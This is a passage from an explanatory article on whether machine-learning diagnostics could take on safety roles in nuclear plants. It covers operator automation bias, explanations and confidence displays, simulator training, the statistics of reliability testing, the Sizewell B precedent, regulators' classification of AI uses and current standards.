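Control-room operators could do better or worse than the radiologists in these experiments. The radiologists worked alone and judged single images, whereas a reactor crew has several people, written procedures and many instruments. Dratsch and colleagues also set the AI's error rate far higher than a plant would accept. But rarer errors might make operators less watchful, and several people can share a mistaken belief, as the operators did at Three Mile Island.

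### Rejected advice and ignored alarms

People also reject correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), both members of the American public and cadets at the US Military Academy rejected correct AI advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These percentages are shares of all trials, including those with correct advice, so they are not comparable with the radiologists' error rates.

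*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found the opposite pattern among physicians. Over-reliance on an AI system built on OpenAI's o3, a model since superseded, was 23.9%, and distrust of its correct answers was 4.6%. The researchers counted physicians as trusting an output if they ranked it first of three for reliance, which isn't the same as acting on it. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs, appears to vary in size with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A figure from one setting is therefore weak evidence about operators in a control room.

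False alarms are the most likely reason for plant operators to ignore a diagnostic. If it detects 99% of faults but operators have learned to check only one alarm in ten, they check fewer than 10% of the faults. If it detected only half the faults but operators checked every alarm, they would check about five times as many faults. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes, and the operators had no quick way to pick out the important ones.

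Operators can also be too quick to assume that nothing is wrong when the diagnostic reports no fault. For example, a crew that would find 80% of faults unaided could miss more unfamiliar faults if it relied on a diagnostic that detects 90% of familiar faults but only 20% of unfamiliar ones.

| How the crew works | Familiar faults found | Unfamiliar faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Without the diagnostic | 80% | 80% |
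| With it, while still looking independently | 98% | 84% |
| With it, looking only after an alarm | 90% | 20% |

A crew that stops looking for faults itself still does better than before on familiar ones, so the plant's records might show an improvement. The loss would appear only in an unfamiliar accident. *What is Human in Judgment?* could not measure this effect because its participants always received advice.

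### Explanations

Adelard recommends designing AI systems so that operators can question their outputs, look up the data behind them and return to a trusted state. But it considers current AI unable to meaningfully explain why it produced a particular output, and describes research on explaining complex models as being at an early stage. It also notes that a wrong but highly plausible output may look no different from a right one. In that case, a human supervisor may serve mainly as a "liability sink", someone to take the blame for errors they had no way to detect.

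*An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model* describes software that calculates how relevant each plant measurement was to a neural network's diagnosis. A second model then uses the pattern of relevance to judge whether the diagnosis is trustworthy. This is reasonable, since a pump-fault diagnosis based mostly on an unrelated temperature is suspect. However, the second model could still fail in the same situations as the first.

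An explanation is most useful when it gives operators something to check. At Three Mile Island, steam from the relief valve went into a drain tank, whose safety disk burst after 15 minutes. A diagnostic that reported an open valve and pointed to the rising pressure in that tank would have given the operators strong evidence to check. But a diagnostic that wrongly reported too much water could have named, just as accurately, the high pressuriser level as its most relevant input, which would have reinforced the operators' mistake.

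Experiments so far give little reason to rely on explanations. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) studied 28 clinicians and found that more explanation did not always improve trust or accuracy. In the radiography experiment, wrong advice lowered accuracy despite the heatmaps, although the results do not separate the effect of the heatmap from that of the verdict.

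Adelard makes an exception for models that people can follow naturally, such as decision trees. The status trees for the critical safety functions are already models of this kind. An operator can trace each branch to a measurement and a limit, and can repeat the check by hand if the computer fails.

### Displayed confidence

A confidence figure could warn operators about a doubtful diagnosis, provided it is low when the diagnosis is wrong. In the autism study, clinicians' own confidence averaged 1.09 without the aid and 1.33 with it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Their confidence did not vary with the aid's accuracy. The developers plan to show the model's certainty beside each suggestion, which other researchers have found can improve trust.

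A well-calibrated confidence figure can be correct on average and still mislead operators in unfamiliar accidents, when they most need a warning. Suppose a model makes 1000 diagnoses at 95% confidence and 950 are right. If ten of the 1000 were unfamiliar accidents, all ten could be among the 50 errors.

A better display might show whether the possible causes call for different actions. If the model ranks a leaking valve above a broken pipe, but both require injection, the operators can keep injecting without determining which has occurred. If the top-ranked cause would justify stopping injection and the next would not, the screen could show this along with the measured conditions for stopping.

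### Delaying the diagnosis

Operators could complete their immediate actions before they see the diagnosis. This follows the order the IAEA describes for emergency procedures, in which operators first verify that the automatic systems have worked. It also lets operators form their own view.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested how the timing of AI advice affected laypeople in Spain, who judged defendants' guilt with erroneous AI support. Wrong advice did more harm when participants saw it before making their own judgment than afterwards. Judging a written case is very different from controlling a plant, but having operators make their own diagnosis before they see the learned one takes little effort and is easy to test in a simulator.

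The delay can do harm when the diagnosis is right. At Three Mile Island, an early report of the open relief valve could have ended the loss of water more than two hours sooner. Designers could therefore delay only the diagnoses that would lead operators to reduce protection. The screen could report a suspected open valve at once, but withhold "false injection signal" until injection had run for 20 minutes. The operators at Three Mile Island stopped both injection pumps well before then.

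### Training with wrong advice

The radiologists lost much of their accuracy after only ten correct suggestions and a few dozen mixed ones. A good plant diagnostic could be right for years. If it gives an operator ten important diagnoses a year and 1% are wrong, the operator sees one wrong diagnosis every ten years on average. Simulator training is the only practical way to give operators experience with wrong diagnoses sooner.

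The choice of errors in drills matters. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of people using imperfect automated advice to avoid ship collisions, made the advice wrong more often on harder problems, which its researchers considered realistic. Drills for reactor operators could likewise put wrong diagnoses in ambiguous accidents instead of using obvious mistakes that any crew would reject. Too many wrong diagnoses could teach operators to reject the right ones as well, or to distrust the diagnostic only in the simulator.

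Trainers would therefore need to include correct advice and measure the crew's actions as well as its diagnosis. A crew can accept a wrong cause and still protect the reactor by injecting until the measured conditions allow it to stop. It can also reject the wrong cause but leave the reactor unprotected because it turns off the pumps while arguing about the right one.

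## What evidence would support a safety claim

Training can help a crew recover from a wrong diagnosis, but a regulator will also want to know how often the diagnostic is wrong. The owner hardly needs to answer if the diagnostic only prompts a technician to inspect a pump, because the technician can see whether the pump is worn. But if the plant relies on the diagnostic to prevent an accident, the owner has to state a limit on its failures and defend that limit.

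In a recent trial, British nuclear companies and regulators drafted practice safety cases for machine learning. According to ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), the cases rested on the claims that the requirements are defined well enough, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will continue to meet them.

Requirements for a machine-learning diagnostic are harder to define than those for ordinary software. Adelard explains that the training data in effect becomes the specification, because nobody can write down the correct output for every input. Requirements for a reactor trip are easier to define than those for most tasks. Engineers can require the rods to start falling before the fuel passes a stated temperature, then check whether the diagnostic acted in time in each simulated accident.

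### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general international standard for electronic safety systems. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each a range of failure rates for a complete safety function, from sensor to actuator. The standard uses one scale for functions that have to act no more than once a year and another for functions that act more often or continuously.

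| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free test demands needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | 29,956 |

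The last column, which is not part of the standard, gives the number of demands needed to show with 95% confidence that a function reaches the easier end of each range.

Four pressure channels with 5% shared failures miss about 0.0005 of demands, which is within the numerical range for SIL 3, but a SIL also has requirements beyond a failure rate. Engineers calculate a failure rate for hardware that wears out, but for software they mostly follow techniques that the standard lists for each level. A learned model does not wear out, and there is no settled list of techniques for building one, so an owner who needs a failure rate has to get it largely from testing.

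Nuclear plants mostly use their own safety classes instead of SILs. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC describe IEC 61513 as the nuclear "daughter" of IEC 61508. The American standard IEEE 603 centers on tolerating any single failure. The SIL ranges are still convenient for comparing claims.

### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose that a component fails on each demand with probability p, independently of the other demands. The probability that it gets through n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is no higher than p, testers need enough demands that a component this bad would pass at most 5% of the time:

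(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

To show with 95% confidence that a component's failure rate is at most one in 10,000 demands, a test needs about 30,000 demands without a failure. For 99% confidence, it needs about 46,000. If the component fails once during the test, the number needed for 95% confidence rises to about 47,400.

A component that only just meets a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 demands will probably not get through 30,000 test demands without a failure. Even if its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, it has only a 22% chance of passing. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. Developers need a component about ten times better than the claim to have a good chance of proving it.

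Real demands are too rare to provide 30,000 tests. If each of the 94 American reactors has one every two years, the whole fleet would need more than 600 years. At ten minutes per accident, one simulator could run that many in 208 days and ten could do it in three weeks, which is manageable. A learned controller that acts continuously is harder to test, because even SIL 1 would require about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, of operation without a dangerous failure.

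Testers have to count demands, not readings. If a diagnostic scores 100 simulated accidents 300 times each, it makes 30,000 decisions, but successive readings from one accident are closely related, so the test covers only 100 demands. If the diagnostic misses none of the accidents, the test supports an upper limit of about 3% on the probability of failure per demand, at 95% confidence.

The same formula applies to inspection. In one use in ONR's trial, a model would examine X-ray images of welds, with a target of detecting 90% of serious defects at 95% confidence. Under the formula, the model could meet that target by finding all 29 defects in a test of 29. Its developers trained and tested it only on images with defects, so their tests could not show how often it would reject a sound weld. A radiographer would check every image the model flagged as showing a serious defect, but only a sample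 of those it cleared. If the sample were 5%, the radiographer would see only about one in 20 of the defects the model missed.

### Why "representative" is the hard word

The formula assumes that the test demands resemble real ones, both in kind and in proportion. If a share wᵢ of real demands is of kind i, and the component misses a fraction pᵢ of them, then overall

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Suppose 1% of real demands are of a kind the simulator never produces, and the diagnostic misses all of them. It can pass all 30,000 tests and still miss at least 1 real demand in 100, a hundred times the claimed limit. To be sure of staying within twice the limit, the owner would have to show that the omitted kinds make up no more than 1 in 10,000 real demands, but nobody knows the frequencies of rare accidents that precisely.

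Engineers don't need to know the proportions if they test each kind separately. If there are ten kinds and the diagnostic passes 30,000 tests of each, no mixture of the ten should produce more than one failure in 10,000. That takes 300,000 tests and gives no information about an eleventh kind. Each kind also varies widely. Pipe breaks, for example, can differ in location and size, in the reactor's power at the time, and in which sensors are already out of service.

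Conventional setpoints depend on simulated accidents too. But a bistable that trips at 2385 psig will also trip at 2400, so a few tests are enough to infer much of its behavior at the values in between. A learned model's output can change abruptly between tested points, so testing it depends much more on sampling the right conditions.

If the simulator contains an error, tests run on it are unrepresentative, and running more of them would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

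### Why retraining restarts the count

Adelard points out that test results apply only to the version tested. Because retraining can change a model's output for any input, 30,000 successful tests no longer count once developers retrain the model. If they retrained it every month and each version needed 208 days on a simulator, no version would complete its tests before the next one replaced it.

If developers used earlier test failures to improve the model, they need to test the new version on fresh demands, because the old tests have become part of its training. They also have to report every attempt. A model exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so if developers test 20 such versions, each on fresh demands, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

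ONR is more flexible about changes in general and suggests that owners assess which ones require full revalidation. That is reasonable for a new display or a faster processor that gives the same outputs. It seems hard to apply to a retrained model, because nobody can predict which outputs will differ.

Freezing the model does not preserve the evidence indefinitely either, because changes to the plant can make the earlier tests unrepresentative.

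### The precedent of Sizewell B

Regulators faced a similar problem with Sizewell B, a pressurised-water reactor in Suffolk, England, which started up in 1995 with a computer-based primary protection system containing about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could calculate a failure probability from the code, and many specialists doubted that anyone could justify a very low one.

The safety argument had two parts: evidence about how the supplier had developed the software, and an independent examination of the finished software. Independent specialists analysed the source code mathematically, checked that the compiled program matched it, and tested the equipment with simulated plant transients. British policy still has these two parts, which Adelard lists as "production excellence" and "independent confidence building measures".

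The designers also limited how much the plant depended on the software. A secondary protection system, built from magnetic logic with no software, covers the more frequent faults. The original target for the computer system was one missed trip in 10,000 demands, but the final safety case is usually said to have needed only one in 1,000. About 4,600 failure-free demands would support the one-in-1,000 figure with 99% confidence. If a separate backup independently missed one demand in 10,000, both systems would miss the same demand about once in 10 million.

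An owner could follow much of this precedent with a learned component by freezing the model, making a modest claim and keeping a different kind of backup, but the examination of the code does not carry over. Engineers can check that the program running a model will not crash, but Adelard notes that they can usually test the trained model only as a black box. The evidence about development is also weaker, because good practice for training models is still changing. Sizewell B therefore supports using a system whose reliability is uncertain, provided the plant does not need it to be very reliable, but gives less support to relying on software that nobody can inspect.

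### The regulators' four categories

In a 2024 joint paper, the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC classify nuclear uses of AI by the consequences of failure and the AI's level of autonomy.

| | People can check the output before anyone uses it | Little or no opportunity to check |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Region 1 | Region 2 |
| Failure could significantly affect safety | Region 3, such as help with designing or maintaining safety systems | Region 4, such as AI-optimised control and protection |

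Owners have the most freedom in region 1, although the regulators' turbine-maintenance example shows that a seemingly harmless use can affect safety indirectly. In region 3, people need a robust way to check outputs, because a design error in a safety system might stay hidden for years. In region 4, either the AI has to work properly or more robust equipment has to handle its failures.

The boundary between regions 3 and 4 depends on the time available as well as on the software. If operators need ten minutes to check a diagnosis, they can do so during a slow leak but not during a sudden loss of coolant flow. The same diagnostic would be in region 3 for one fault and region 4 for the other.

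The region a learned trip signal falls in depends on the rest of the plant. If the safety case gives an added trip no credit, a miss matters little, because the case already relies on the conventional system alone. A veto is in region 4 regardless of its accuracy, because a wrong veto stops the conventional system from working.

### Whether anyone can quantify the failure probability

The three regulators know of no method to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, so they conclude that a system's integrity may have to come from its architecture. They add that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance.

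Taken literally, the regulators' position goes too far. The 3/p formula works for any black box, however complex, and a frozen model that passed 30,000 well-chosen demands would have real evidence in its favour. The regulators' objection to the formula's assumptions is stronger. The formula assumes that the test demands were representative but cannot show it, and for rare accidents nothing else has shown it either.

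Researchers have proposed more detailed methods, such as dividing the possible inputs into small cells, estimating how often the plant would be in each cell and how often the model would be wrong there, and adding up the products. This is the sum of wᵢpᵢ on a finer scale. With 50 measurements, each classed only as low, normal or high, there are 3⁵⁰ cells, or about 7 × 10²³. Nearly all of them would contain no data, so the result would depend on assumptions about how similar neighbouring cells are.

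Another method, conformal prediction, puts a range around each estimate that contains the true value a chosen fraction of the time, such as 95%. It needs no assumptions about how the model works. But the 95% is an average over conditions like those in the calibration data so, as with a displayed confidence figure, the range could be wrong in every serious accident.

The regulators' objection still stood in 2026. In March, Adelard judged it infeasible for an AI component to match the reliability of conventional software, measured in failures per demand or per year. In April, ONR wrote that research had not yet found suitable ways to assure safety where failure has significant consequences. It also reported signs that suitable architecture may be enough in some applications, which made its position slightly more hopeful than in 2024 but otherwise much the same.

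### What an owner can claim instead

Adelard describes three claims that an owner could make without first proving that the AI component is highly reliable. An owner can use different claims for different hazards in the same system.

| Claim | Example | Main evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Failure is tolerable | A diagnostic that only records trends | No output can cause a hazard, directly or through staff |
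| Other parts prevent the harm | An added trip beside a complete conventional system | The other parts are reliable and independent of the AI |
| The benefit outweighs the risk | A robot that replaces people in hazardous work | Estimates of both the risk removed and the risk added |

The claim that failure is tolerable needs the least evidence about the model, but it limits what the model can do. The owner also has to consider how staff might act on a wrong log or trend.

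A learned diagnostic needs far fewer tests if other parts of the system also prevent the harm. Suppose a plant must miss no more than 1 demand in 100,000 and has good evidence that its conventional system misses no more than 1 in 10,000. A learned backup then has to catch at least nine out of ten of the demands that system misses. By the formula, 29 successful tests would support this with 95% confidence, while a diagnostic that had to meet the whole target alone would need about 300,000.

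But each of the 29 has to be a demand that the conventional system would miss. Testers would need to simulate stuck transmitters, incorrect calibration and wrong setpoints in realistic proportions. If more than a tenth of the conventional system's misses come from causes that also prevent the diagnostic from detecting the demand, the diagnostic cannot catch nine out of ten of those misses, however well its developers train it. The same question about independence applies to monitors and fallback controllers.

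The claim about benefits follows from British law, which requires owners to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of AI that handles material in a glove box, a sealed cabinet where workers handle radioactive material through gloves. Workers would receive less radiation, and the risk of the AI damaging the cabinet might be negligible in comparison. Adelard adds that such an argument will probably fail if recovering from the AI's mistakes is much more dangerous than the original task.

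A safety claim is difficult to support for a reactor trip. Benefits such as a reduction in false trips can be measured because false trips are common enough, but missed trips are so rare that the owner can only estimate the harm. A fair comparison would use a cautious upper limit for that harm, which will be high without data from thousands of representative demands.

### The RegLab exercise

Regulators and industry tried out some of these arguments in RegLab, an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency project in which they examine a realistic but hypothetical use of a new technology. The first full round ran from August to October 2025, according to *International Regulatory Sandbox* (Sefta and Smeatham, 2025). The project has support from regulators or technical bodies in Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Britain and the United States.

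The participants included regulators, plant owners and technology specialists. They considered an AI system that looks for anomalies in live plant data, wrote a mock case covering safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection, and examined the case over two workshops. Nuclear News reports that they saw significant potential value in such a system but saw its technical justification as an unsolved problem.

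The finding that explainability alone is insufficient for high-consequence uses applies to diagnostics because a diagnostic can explain only the alarms it raises. When it misses a fault, there is no alarm to explain, so even many good explanations provide little evidence of how many faults it misses. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency adds that the justifications must be quantifiable and auditable, and it treats well-governed, representative data as equally important. Participants suggested independent checks of the data and tight boundaries to keep a model within the conditions it was trained on.

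To justify running a plant closer to its limits, an owner would have to show how large the model's errors can be. If the owner measures 59 randomly chosen errors, the largest is at least as big as 95% of all errors, with 95% confidence, because the chance that all 59 fall among the smallest 95% is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 0.05. Covering 99.99% of errors with the same confidence would take about 30,000 measurements. Errors measured before the change also may not represent the new conditions, because the plant was running further from its limits.

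The exercise did not approve anything, and Sefta and Smeatham describe a regulatory sandbox as neither an endorsement of a technology nor a short cut through existing processes. The NEA's summary recommends that working groups develop guidance on testing AI, on the practical limits of its use and on handling the remaining risk through defence in depth. Later rounds are planned for 2026 and 2027 on AI in operational support, in writing safety cases and in cyber security.

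### What the rules allow

No general rule forbids learned components in nuclear safety systems, but no nuclear standard explains how to justify one. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions artificial intelligence mainly as a way of correcting faults. It makes no recommendation about this technique at SIL 1 and recommends against it at SIL 2 and above, where an engineer who uses it anyway has to justify the choice. The entry predates modern machine learning and covers only one use, so it is a poor guide to a learned diagnostic.

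The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is meant to fill the gap. It separates AI that makes decisions within a safety function from AI that only assists the function, AI used to develop it, and AI outside it that could affect it indirectly. It also sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that engineers can develop under existing safety standards, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no adequate methods are known.

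The 2024 document is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements as well as guidance and examples. The successor does not seem to have been available by March 2026, when Adelard's overview of standards still listed the 2024 report. Once published, it will apply to industry in general, and nuclear regulators will still have to decide how far to accept it.

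In the United States, the NRC completed a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides in October 2024 and found them generally sufficient to accommodate AI. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Southwest Research Institute, which did the review, found potential gaps in 71 guides and grouped them into eight categories. The largest category covers periodic testing and monitoring, which the guides assume people will do. Others include calculations, initial testing, safety software and operator training.

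The institute considered the guides on safety software adequate for AI but thought they might need additions. It also wanted designs to detect inputs unlike the training data, recognise abnormal outputs and stop errors from spreading. The regulations themselves limit learned models in a few areas. Calculations of emergency core cooling and of how well metal resists cracking must use physics-based models.

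"Generally sufficient" means that the rules allow an owner to apply, not that the NRC would approve the application. The agency's current account of its work, last reviewed in November 2026, mostly describes research, workshops and language models for analysing documents. It mentions no new guide for learned components in protection systems. An owner would have to compare the design with existing standards, identify the gaps and propose ways to manage them, as the 2024 paper recommends.

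Britain's rules set goals and leave owners to choose how to meet them. ONR found no fundamental reason why the two uses in its trial would conflict with those rules, but the finding is not a formal regulatory position. Both uses concern inspection and waste, where other steps limit the effect of an error.

### The case for a safety role, and the case against

Excluding learned diagnostics from safety also gives up a benefit, because early repairs can prevent demands on the protection system. If a diagnostic halved those demands, it would also halve the expected number of missed trips, and the owner could measure this benefit without knowing the model's failure probability. Across 94 reactors, a fall from 47 demands a year to about 24 would be easy to notice, although other improvements could also contribute.

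Supporters can also compare AI with human operators. Regulators license people for safety tasks without proof that they fail only once in 10,000 demands, and RegLab participants suggested using the industry's knowledge of human decisions to set expectations for AI. The comparison is useful for modest claims but not for larger ones, because different crews make different mistakes, while every copy of a model makes the same ones.

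The main argument against a safety role for AI is that simpler equipment is easier to understand. The 2024 paper favours the simplest technology that can do the job. Adelard argues that if engineers can specify the correct output for every input, they can probably write conventional software to produce it, and that if they cannot, they have no complete standard against which to test the AI.

This objection is strong, but it does not apply to every case. After a simulated accident, engineers can see whether a trip was necessary, even if no simple formula could have predicted it from the early measurements. They can therefore grade the diagnostic's answers without being able to write a program that produces them. The objection still applies when the simulator is wrong, because the grades are then wrong too.

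ONR suggests starting with strict controls and relaxing some of them as experience accumulates. For a trip function, the relevant experience is the number of real demands, since years of quiet operation show little about how a model behaves in an accident. During a trial in which the diagnostic has no authority to act, an owner could record whether it would have tripped the reactor in time. If the owners of 94 similar reactors did this with the same frozen model, they would collect the 29 demands needed for a 1-in-10 claim in about seven months. A 1-in-100 claim would take more than six years, and a 1-in-1000 claim more than 60. Most of those demands would be ordinary ones that the conventional system handled correctly, so the record would still provide little evidence about the rare cases in which a backup is needed.
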